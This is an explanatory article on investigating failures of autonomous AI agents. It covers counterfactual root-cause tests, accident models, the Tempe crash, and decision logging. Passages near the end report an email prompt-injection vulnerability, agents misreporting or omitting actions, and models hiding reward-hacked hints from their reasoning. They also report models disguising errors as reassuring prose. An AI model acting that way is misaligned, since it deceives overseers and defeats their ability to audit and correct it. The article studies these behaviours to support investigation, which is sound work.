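# Root-Cause Investigation of Failures in Autonomous AI Agents

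## What an investigation of an agent failure has to explain

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Agents now repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data, and companies are moving them into their core business processes. When an agent deletes the wrong data, buys the wrong goods or acts outside its task, someone has to find out why and decide what to change. This work is called root-cause investigation. It borrows from accident investigation and software debugging, but both must be adapted for agents. The invented case below shows why.

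### An order for 3,960 lamps

A wholesaler instructs an agent to keep 4,000 lamps of a certain model in stock. Every morning the agent reads the current quantity from a feed produced by the warehouse's software and orders whatever is missing. One night the team that runs the software installs an update that makes the feed count cases of 100 instead of single lamps. Nobody tells the purchasing department, and the field is still named "quantity" and still holds a number with no unit. The next morning there are 4,000 lamps on the shelves, but the feed shows 40, so the agent orders 3,960 more. The supplier's order form counts single lamps, so the warehouse ends up with 7,960. Two days after the order, the warehouse manager finds pallets blocking the aisles.

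Two pieces of software sit between the feed and the order. One is the model, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is everything the model is given when it produces its next step. In this case, that is the instruction, a description of the available tools, and the results of earlier steps. The model produces only text, some of which is a request to run a tool, so it cannot look at a shelf itself.

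The other piece is the harness, the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four elements that a harness must have: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way of deciding what enters and leaves the context; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. The wholesaler's harness has all four, but it has no limit on the size of an order.

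The run takes three steps. The model first requests the stock figure, and the harness queries the feed and adds the result, 40, to the context. The model then writes a few lines of reasoning (its chain of thought), calculates a shortfall of 3,960 and calls the ordering tool, which returns a confirmation. Finally, it reports that the missing lamps are on their way. The run's trajectory is the ordered record of its contexts, reasoning, tool calls and results. Real trajectories are longer. The ones that Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* averaged 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work in a computer terminal, and some ran to 200.

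### Symptom, cause and root cause

The blocked aisles are the symptom, meaning what somebody noticed. Nobody can tell from a symptom alone where to make the repair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 failed runs that shared one symptom, a faulty verification, but whose errors had five different kinds of origin. A language model did the classifying, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

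Investigators trace a symptom to its causes by asking whether the failure would still have occurred if a given condition had been different. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) applies this counterfactual test to each item on a list of possible causes. An item stays on the list as a cause if correcting it would have prevented the outcome, and is removed otherwise. NASA uses the term "contributing factor" for a condition that may have helped bring about the outcome but whose removal alone would not have prevented it. The test gives these answers for the lamps.

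| Suppose this had been different | Would the aisles still have been blocked? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had not placed the order | No | Immediate cause |
| The feed had gone on counting single lamps | No | Cause, one step further back |
| Every quantity in the feed had carried its unit, and the harness had converted it | No | Root cause: the missing unit |
| The harness had held unusually large orders for a person's approval | Probably not | Cause: a missing barrier |
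| The purchasing manager had read the list of orders the next morning | Yes, though for a shorter time | Contributing factor |
| The wholesaler had used a newer model | Probably | Not a cause, as far as anyone can tell without trying it |

Some of these answers depend on details that an investigator would have to check. If the supplier dispatches within the hour and accepts no cancellations, the unread list of orders is only a contributing factor. With a slower supplier, reading the list early would have stopped the delivery, and the manager's habit would rank higher among the causes.

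Several items pass the test, which is normal, since NASA expects an undesired outcome to have more than one root cause. Unlike other causes, a root cause is one whose correction would prevent similar failures as well as this one. Switching the feed back to single lamps would fix the lamp orders but leave the next change of format just as invisible. A rule that holds large orders for approval would help more, but it wouldn't catch orders that are too small. If another product's feed changed from cases to single units, the stock would look a hundred times larger than it was, the agent would order nothing, and the shelves would empty. Attaching a unit to every quantity would prevent both kinds of error. Dr. Dobb's' *Failure Analysis* lists incorrect units among the root causes of real mishaps in NASA's investigations.

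Investigators could go on to ask why the feed had no units, why the warehouse team could change it without telling anyone, and why no one in the company was responsible for the connection between the two departments. NASA advises them to continue until they find causes in the organisation (its budgets, policies and management decisions), reach a problem their own organisation cannot correct, or run out of data.

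Engineers who work on agents often stop sooner. In Microsoft's *Design root cause analysis for agent failures*, a training page about a fictional retailer, a newly installed model begins to write prices with a currency sign, the payment system rejects them, and customers cannot check out. The page lists the new model's output as the root cause and the lack of any check on price format as a contributing factor. By NASA's test, the missing check looks more like a cause, since a check before release would probably have kept the faulty prices from reaching customers. The classification matters because people feel obliged to fix causes but tend to put off fixing contributing factors.

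The immediate cause needs the most care because people tend to blame it first. A competent clerk who saw a stock of 40 and a target of 4,000 would also have ordered 3,960 lamps, so the obvious remedies, a stricter instruction or a better model, may not address the problem. The order was locally reasonable, meaning that a competent agent with the same information would also have placed it. Rahman and colleagues use the same principle in their definition of an error, which they judge on the evidence available at the time. The order is also the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run, which is roughly what researchers mean by a decisive error. The step that decided the outcome and the condition that most needs correcting can therefore be in quite different places.

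This explanation assumes that nothing in the agent's context contradicted the feed. Suppose the context had also contained yesterday's figure, 4,000, and a sales report showing that the wholesaler had sold no lamps since. A careful clerk would then have phoned to check before ordering anything. The order and the pallets in the aisle would be the same, but the agent's handling of the evidence would now be among the causes, along with the feed.

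### Why ordinary debugging falls short

Hardly any of the usual routine for debugging a program is available when an agent fails. In that routine, the faulty program stops with an error message and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when it failed. The programmer runs the program again on the same input, sees the same failure, follows the code line by line to the mistake, and corrects it.

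A failed run may produce no error message. Forty was a valid number, the query succeeded, and the supplier's system accepted the order. Every component worked as designed. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct on its own.

Language models add a difficulty that older software did not have, because they write fluent reports about what they have just done. The wholesaler's agent ended its run by reporting that the missing lamps were on their way, which would have reassured anyone who read it. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) calls a failure silent when its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on, and considers such failures most dangerous when the model turns an error into plausible prose for the user. Wu's evidence comes from 22 incidents in a single personal-assistant system,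 so it cannot show how common this is elsewhere, but the mechanism is not specific to that system.

The mistake may also be far from where the failure appears. In a stack trace the two are usually close together. But according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), in a trajectory of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have come to depend on it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in the failed coding runs it annotated. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, but it took until about step 16 for half to show outward evidence of trouble. When several agents work together, the one that reports a problem may have had no part in causing it. In Microsoft's fictional case, the engineers examined the payment agent first and found nothing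 wrong with it. The lamp order is a more extreme case, because the feed changed before the run began and the aisles filled up after it ended. Even a complete and accurate trajectory would therefore contain neither the origin of the failure nor the harm.

Repeating the run may not reproduce the failure, because the same input can give different outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Operators can turn off this random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. However, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still do not give identical answers at this setting.

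*LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. A provider's servers process requests together in batches of varying size, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. In a run of many steps, one changed word can lead to a different tool call, a different result and a different outcome. A successful rerun therefore does not show that the fault is gone.

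Even if investigators could reproduce the failure, they would not find a line of code that caused it. In a conventional ordering program, an engineer could open the file and read an instruction to subtract the stock from the target. The agent's subtraction came from a model, an enormous array of numbers adjusted by training, which nobody can read as a sequence of instructions. The chain of thought helps, since it may well contain the sentence "stock is 40, target is 4,000", but it is another output of the same model, and an investigator cannot assume that it lists everything that influenced the choice. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* notes that people can usually trace the logic behind a human mistake, while finding where and why an agent went wrong is slow manual work.

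### What the investigator needs

The engineer who gets the call about the pallets starts work two days after the order. By then the warehouse team may have noticed its mistake and switched the feed back, in which case the feed shows a correct figure. The supplier's records contain an order for 3,960 lamps and the time it arrived, which fits several explanations. The feed may have supplied 40, or it may have supplied 4,000 and the harness cut off two digits when it built the context, or the context may have held the right figure and the model misread it. Each explanation calls for a different repair in a different department, and the engineer can tell them apart only by knowing what the model had in its context when it decided. The investigation therefore needs more than a log of the agent's actions. It first needs a record of that context made at the time, because nobody can reliably reconstruct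 it later.

Suppose the record exists and shows the figure 40. The engineer then knows that the agent acted reasonably on a false number, but the trajectory contains no further clue about where the number came from. The engineer has to look upstream of the step where the harm appeared, at the data, tools, instructions and configuration that fed it. One way to start is to list what changed shortly before the first bad run. Microsoft's training page lists checks for a new model version, an edited prompt, a failing tool, altered routing between agents and a changed setting, in that order. These checks would not lead directly to the cause of the lamp error, because the update was to another department's software and the tool that read the feed was working normally. Someone would have to compare the figure in the record with a count of the stock on the shelves. If that comparison leads the team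 to label every quantity with its unit, they have made an upstream fix, which changes what the agent receives and leaves the ordering step alone.

The engineer's account is still only plausible. It claims that the agent would have ordered nothing if the feed had shown 4,000, but that run never took place. The engineer can test the claim by restoring the saved context, confirming that the agent orders 3,960 lamps again, then changing the figure to 4,000 and checking whether the agent still places an order. This should be easy in the lamp case, because almost any agent would place the original order.

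A failure is harder to investigate when it is rare. Suppose the context did include the sales report, and the agent normally consults it and queries the figure, but in one run out of 2,000 it places the order instead. An engineer who repeats the run 100 times has about a 95% chance of seeing no failure, and could easily conclude that the agent is sound. Engineers call a failure that appears in a very small share of runs a tail failure. To investigate one, they need to make it happen more often or run the agent enough times for it to appear.

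The reruns also need a copy of the agent's environment. If the ordering tool is still connected to the supplier, each rerun that reproduces the failure will order another 3,960 lamps, so the harness has to replace the tool with one that returns a realistic confirmation without placing an order. The harness also has to control, or at least log, whatever was random in the original run. Huo and colleagues report that current testing frameworks give only limited support for this.

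## What accident investigation and software debugging had worked out by 2023

Engineers who investigate failed agents took most of their ideas from accident investigation and software debugging. By 2023, researchers who studied accidents in medicine, aviation and nuclear power had worked out how to explain a harmful action without stopping at the person who took it. Software engineers had built tools to trace a fault across many machines, repeat a failed run and cut a failing input down to the part that causes the failure.

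### Explaining a harmful action

The psychologist James Reason made the best-known argument for looking beyond the person nearest the harm. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) distinguishes a person approach from a system approach. Investigators who take the person approach look for whoever made the mistake and recommend retraining, another procedure or discipline. Those who take the system approach expect people to make mistakes and ask why the defences didn't stop this one from causing harm.

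Reason compares the defences of a hazardous operation (alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff, procedures) to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reports that Reason developed this model over about ten years and that John Wreathall directly influenced it.

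The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, as when the Chernobyl operators switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition comes from an earlier decision by a designer, a manager or the author of a procedure. It can have no effect for years, and the decision need not have been a mistake. In the wholesaler's lamp case, the order corresponds to the active failure, and the quantity field without a unit is a latent condition that did no harm until the warehouse updated its software. Reason prefers to correct latent conditions because people can find them before an accident, whereas the form of the next unsafe act is hard to foresee.

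Safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that what people did made sense to them at the time, given what they knew, where their attention was and what they were trying to achieve. He calls this the local rationality principle. An investigator who still finds an action baffling needs to lay out, moment by moment, what the person could see, leaving out everything that became known later. The term "locally reasonable action" applies the same principle to agents.

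Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thought that Reason's model still treated an accident as a chain of failures. Slides from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, draw on her work and list the domino and Swiss cheese models as versions of one chain-of-events model. Such models are a poor fit for systems run largely by software, where every component can work as designed and the whole can still do harm, as happened in the warehouse. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) therefore treats safety as a problem of control.

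Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from safety constraints, which define what must never happen. A control structure of people, organisations and machines has to enforce them, with each level sending commands to the level below and receiving feedback from it. Every controller has a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. Accidents happen when the structure fails to enforce a constraint, often because a controller's process model no longer matches reality. The wholesaler's agent had 40 lamps in its process model, the feedback that should have corrected the figure had no unit, and no part of the system was responsible for preventing an order larger than the shelves could hold.

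CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. The investigator collects the facts, draws the control structure, and asks what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right. The investigator then looks for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication between departments, and finally proposes improvements. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021) reports that limited time and knowledge hinder the use of CAST in healthcare.

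*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the choice of accident model affects what an inquiry finds. In the domino model of the 1930s, four of the five dominoes mainly concern the person, so an investigator who uses it will probably blame a person.

### The dispute over "root cause"

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise from the late 1990s, the physician Richard Cook rejects the search for a root cause altogether. He argues that hazardous systems have so many defences that no single fault is enough to cause a catastrophe. Several small faults have to combine, each necessary but none sufficient on its own. An investigator who isolates one of them as the cause leaves out the combination that did the harm. Cook suspects that people do this because they need something specific to blame.

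Cook also doubts that the usual remedies work. Investigators know the outcome, so the warning signs look more obvious to them than they did to the people involved, and they judge those people's decisions too harshly. They then try to block the last action that led to the accident. Cook thinks this achieves little, because the mix of latent faults keeps changing and an identical accident was already very unlikely. The new safeguard also makes the system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail.

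Other critics of the root cause disagree with him about recurrence. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn of "root cause seduction", in which an organisation fixes symptoms but not the process that causes them, and keeps having the same accident. Reason likewise holds that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns regardless of who is on duty. Which view fits depends on how long the contributing conditions last. A tired nurse and a mislabelled syringe may never coincide again, but a data field without a unit stays in the software until someone changes it, and any agent that reads the field could misinterpret it.

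In practice, an inquiry must still choose what to change, because nobody can correct every flaw. Cook himself names cost as the main obstacle. Cook's premise that each contributor was necessary makes the choice possible, because it implies that correcting any one of them would have prevented this accident. Investigators can then ask which correction would prevent the most other accidents at an acceptable cost, and keep the term "root cause" for whatever it corrects.

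The reply answers only part of Cook's objection. The test imagines one condition changed and assumes that everything else stays the same, but a real correction has side effects. If the wholesaler holds every large order for approval, the manager may get used to approving them without reading them, and an urgent order may wait over a weekend. Investigators should check a recommended change for such effects before they count it as a fix.

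### Tools from software engineering

Cook's treatise reached software through the people who keep large websites running. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a 2009 post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw said it should be required reading for his industry. In a 2012 post there, *each necessary but only jointly sufficient*, he observed that engineers often settle for a simple cause because they find failure uncomfortable to discuss and want the investigation over.

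Allspaw's answer was the blameless postmortem, which he described the same year from his work at the online marketplace Etsy. After an outage, the engineers involved give a detailed account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Reason had argued in medicine and aviation that an organisation learns about its weak points only if staff report them, and that staff report them only if they trust that an honest mistake will not be held against them. The lamp investigation depends on the same trust, because someone in the warehouse team has to mention the update.

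Engineers' accounts are of limited use when a fault passes through machines that none of them was watching. At Google, a single web search could involve thousands of machines. Dapper, the tracing system that Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues described in 2010, gives each incoming request an identifier, which every program passes on when it calls another. Each program logs its share of the work, called a span, with the start and end times and the identifier of the span that requested it. The spans form a tree that shows engineers which call was slow or failed. To limit overhead, the first production version kept about one request in 1,024, which is enough to catch a fault that occurs thousands of times a day but misses most rare ones. A basic span also does not record why a program made a call, because engineers could look that up in the code.

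With a trace, an engineer can examine a failed run but cannot repeat it. Record-and-replay tools such as rr, which Mozilla engineers developed to debug Firefox, make the run repeatable. The tool records all the outside input a program receives, including data from files and the network, and the exact points at which the computer switched between tasks. During replay, rr supplies the same values at the same points, so the program repeats the failed run instruction by instruction. An engineer therefore needs to record a rare crash only once to study it repeatedly.

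The recorded input may be very long, with only a small part of it causing the crash. Andreas Zeller's delta debugging finds that part automatically by running the program on smaller and smaller pieces of the input. Suppose an inventory program crashes on an eight-line file because lines 3 and 6 contain the same product code, but the programmer doesn't yet know that this is the cause.

| Lines given to the program | Crash? | Consequence |
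|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | No, both times | Neither half is enough, so cut the file into quarters |
| Each quarter alone | No, all four times | Try leaving out one quarter at a time |
| 3–8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Keep 5 and 6 for now |
| 3–6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | No, all four times | Try leaving out one line at a time |
| 4, 5, 6 | No | Keep 3 |
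| 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 3, 6 | Yes | Discard 5 and stop |

The procedure skips combinations it has already tried, and it stops when removing any one of the remaining lines would make the crash disappear. In effect, it applies NASA's counterfactual test to each line experimentally. Deleting the eight lines one by one would have taken fewer than 16 runs, but on long inputs, removing large blocks early saves a lot of work. Zeller and Hildebrandt reported in 2002 that their tool had reduced 896 lines of a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line. In the same case study, it reduced 95 user actions to three, and the whole study took 139 test runs. The procedure finds the trigger, but people still have to decide whether the program should handle duplicate codes or whether the file should never have contained them.

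### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, led the inquiry. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the driving system's log of detected objects, their classifications and their predicted paths.

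| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
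| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new, so the predictions repeatedly failed to account for her steady walk towards the car's lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. The designers had also not given pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The system could sometimes infer such a path if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

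The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. To prevent violent stops after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert when this pause began. When the pause ended, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had reserved full braking for collisions it could still avoid.

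A log of speed and braking would have shown hardly any of this. It would have shown the car travelling at about 44 mph, slowing slightly over the last second and a half and hitting the woman at 39 mph, with the operator braking 0.7 seconds later. The system had begun to slow for a right turn, which it had planned 3.6 seconds before the impact, but an investigator with only this log could easily mistake the slowing for a late response to her. The same figures would also fit sensors that had missed her entirely, which would need a different repair. Volvo's own recorders held only 8 to 15 seconds of data, and the unit that logged the car's factory-fitted safety functions had nothing on them because they were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

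The driving log did not show why the operator reacted so late. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving.

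The investigators then asked why nobody had noticed or prevented this. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The group had no safety division. It trained its operators to expect jaywalking pedestrians, but its software designers had not planned for them.

The NTSB formally named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the inattention that sets in when people watch a machine that seldom fails) as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. The classification software and the delayed braking appear only in the findings, as risks that Uber had failed to manage or had increased. This ranking is open to dispute. Volvo simulated the crash with its own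 emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. By NASA's test, switching that braking off looks like a cause. But the ranking had little influence on the board's recommendations, which went to Uber, the federal road-safety agency, the state of Arizona and an association of vehicle administrators.

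Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. By the time it resumed testing that December, the company had changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, allow for jaywalking and brake without the earlier pause. A simulation that combines several corrections cannot show which of them would have been enough by itself.

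### Which assumptions agents break

The Tempe investigators could rely on three conditions that an agent built on a language model does not provide. One is repeatable execution. Delta debugging needs the program to produce the same result every time it runs on the same input. If the stock program crashed in only half of the runs that contained both duplicate lines, the chance of seeing all four crashes in the table would be 1 in 16, and each missing crash would lead the procedure to keep lines unrelated to the fault. A record-and-replay tool can play back a model's saved replies, but they no longer apply once the investigator changes what the model reads, and the model then has to produce new ones.

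These methods also assume a fixed program. The NTSB could identify the exact software version in the car, and Uber's other cars of that model ran the same version. An agent's behaviour depends on its context as well as its software, and the context grows during the run. A web page or tool result can contain a sentence that works as an instruction, so two runs of the same version may in effect follow different programs.

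The investigators could also read most of the rules behind the car's decisions. Engineers could explain that reclassifying an object erased its history, and they could find and change the code responsible. It was harder to explain why the classification alternated between vehicle, bicycle and "other". The NTSB gives no rule for this and remarks that identifying objects is a challenging task for any automated driving system. This opaque part of Uber's system supplied labels to rules that people had written, whereas the model in a language-model agent also chooses the actions, and the readable rules are mostly in the harness.

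## Recording what the agent knew when it decided, 2023 to 2026

An agent's context guides much of the behavior that written rules governed in the Tempe car, but the context is lost when the run ends unless the harness saves it. Engineers have therefore begun to log decisions as well as calls. The research is recent; all 90 studies that Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* date from 2024 or later, although their search went back to 2023.

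### Two records of one order

A conventional log might hold a single line about the wholesaler's lamp order:

```
06:00:14   place_order   ok   212 ms
```

The line gives the time, tool, status and duration. That is enough to find a tool that crashes or takes too long, but it doesn't even include the quantity. A decision record preserves what the agent could see, what it was permitted to do, what it chose and any reason it gave. The table shows a possible record for the same call, with invented values.

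| Field | Entry for the lamp order | Question it answers | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact context | Target 4,000; stock result "quantity: 40" | What figures did the model receive? | Lost, because the feed may have changed since |
| Model version | The dated version that replied | Had the provider switched models? | The provider may know |
| Prompt version | Purchasing prompt, version 12 | Had someone edited the instruction? | Recoverable if the team keeps dated copies |
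| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed | What settings should a rerun use? | Usually recoverable from the harness's configuration |
| Tools offered | Read stock, place order | Could the agent have asked a person? | Lost if the harness selects tools for each run |
| Permissions in force | Any quantity, no approval needed | Did the agent exceed its authority? | Lost if someone has changed them since |
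| Data versions | Stock feed, release 8.3 | Had the source changed? | Only the warehouse team can say |
| Reasoning text | "Stock is 40, target is 4,000" | What reason did the model give? | Lost, because a rerun produces new text |
| Chosen action | Order 3,960 lamps | What exactly did the agent request? | The supplier knows only what reached it |
| Result | Confirmation for 3,960 lamps | Did the tool do what the agent requested? | The supplier's records may show it |

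With this record, the engineer investigating two days later can compare the order with the previous morning's run. The quantity has dropped from 4,000 to 40 and the feed has gone from release 8.2 to 8.3, so the engineer calls the warehouse team next. The data version is the only field that points to a possible cause outside the run, but it is easy to miss because the harness can log a release number only if the feed publishes one.

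The context field has to contain the text the model received. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a format called the Agent Execution Record, applies this rule to retrieved documents by identifying the passages that entered the context, not everything the agent could have searched. Otherwise an investigator might conclude that the agent ignored a sales report it had never opened. The record should also include the raw result of each tool call, so that an investigator can see whether the harness changed it before it entered the context.

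Even when all this information exists, it may be scattered across several logs. The harness may keep a log for the model, while the permission system and the ordering tool each keep their own, and someone has to match the entries by time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a single evidence record for each decision and having every component that enforces a rule add what it did. The paper distinguishes this record from a debugging log by its readers, who may be auditors or incident responders working long afterwards with only partial access to the system.

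Readers of a record also need to know who wrote it. An Agent Execution Record contains the agent's own report of its steps, so the design adds three independent programs that capture tool calls, shell commands and changes to files. After the session, another program compares the two accounts and scores how well they agree. This can expose an action that the agent left out or misreported, but it can't verify the agent's reasons, because there is no independent record of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. The need is practical, since the investigators of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had to work with altered and incomplete transcripts.

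The logging approaches surveyed by Wang and colleagues commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and costs, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. The reason is mostly technical. A harness already handles inputs and outputs, but someone has to expose the reasoning and attach each permission to the action it allowed. Some tools try to fill the gap afterwards. Watson, for example, reconstructs plausible reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. An investigator should label such text as inference, because the agent never produced it.

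### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Teams that don't want to design their own format can use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common trace formats. It uses the same structure of traces and spans as Google's Dapper. The lamp run would produce one trace with six spans: one for the whole run, three for model calls and two for tool calls.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI specify a name for each piece of information and how strongly tools are expected to record it. The table summarises the *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* as of April 2026.

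| Level | Call to the model | Call to a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider | Type of operation |
| Required in certain cases | Model requested, conversation identifier, random seed, type of error | Type of error |
| Recommended | Model that replied, temperature, token counts, why the output stopped | Tool name, description, call identifier |
| Only if the operator opts in | System instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

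Recording the model requested separately from the model that replied is useful, because a request for a general name such as "gpt-4" may go to a particular dated version. But the figures 40 and 3,960 both fall in the bottom row. At the default settings, the trace of the lamp order would show which model ran, how many tokens it used and that the ordering tool succeeded, which would add little to the conventional log line. Neither list of fields includes the permissions in force or the prompt version, so a team has to add these itself.

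OpenTelemetry doesn't record prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. Operators can keep that default, record the content directly in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. The conventions suggest recording content in spans for settings such as testing before release, and storing it separately in production, where this allows stricter control over who reads it. Separate storage also helps with investigating rare failures. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces, as Dapper did, but a program that uploads content to separate storage should run whether or not the system keeps the trace. The conventions also let tools truncate messages to save space, but the missing text could contain the cause of a failure.

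The standard is unfinished. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the conventions were still marked "Development" in May 2026 after several rounds of changes. For example, version 1.37 renamed the provider field, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, and Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. Software built on version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep the old names unless its operator chooses otherwise. An investigator comparing runs from different systems may therefore have to search for the same information under two names.

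### Matching records to possible causes

A list of fields is easier to defend if each field can confirm or rule out a cause. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups and ask what evidence would reveal each. They draw on methods for analysing human error in aviation and other industries.

System factors are the parts of the agent that stay the same between uses: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the harness. Contextual factors concern the particular task, its tools and the information the agent used. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use these human terms only as categories and do not claim that agents think as people do.

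In the lamp case, the harness's lack of an order limit is a system factor, and the missing unit on the quantity is a contextual one. The agent made no obvious cognitive error, because the order was reasonable given the information it had. If it had ignored a sales report that contradicted the feed, that would have been a cognitive error, specifically one of understanding. A single incident can involve all three kinds of factor, and the boundaries between them are not always sharp. For example, the reward used in training is part of the system but also expresses the task.

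Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into three kinds as well:

- Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every component of the harness. Component logs can show, for example, that a coding agent failed to fix a bug because the harness never passed on all the error messages.
- System documentation includes the exact version of the model and harness, the sampling settings and a log of changes. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the model itself so that they can reconstruct what happened.
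- Tool information covers each tool's version, its access requirements, its errors and its state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

They want incident reports to contain the versions, the basic facts about the tools and the parts of the logs that are not sensitive. Developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep the rest of this information for investigators who ask for it.

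EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues use the case as their worked example, but they could not determine from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the instructions from a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These explanations call for different fixes, and telling them apart would require the activity log and the model's reasoning. The example does not test whether two investigators with full records would classify the same incident the same way.

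### Whether the reasoning text gives the real reason

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A harness can log the retrieved information and the decision but cannot observe how one influenced the other. The chain of thought is the closest thing to a direct account of that influence, and researchers have tested how complete it is.

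To test whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, note the answer, and ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

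In the best-known study of this kind, published by Anthropic in 2025, Chen and colleagues used six types of hint with questions from two exam-style collections, MMLU and GPQA. Some hints appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, while others hid the answer in a visual pattern or in metadata, or offered information that the model should not have used. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation is not necessarily complete.

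Anthropic also found that when training rewarded models for using the hints, they used them more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This was reward hacking, meaning that the models got a good score in a way the designers did not intend. The result is more worrying for investigators because they may be looking for exactly this behaviour, and the reasoning text in that experiment would almost never have revealed it.

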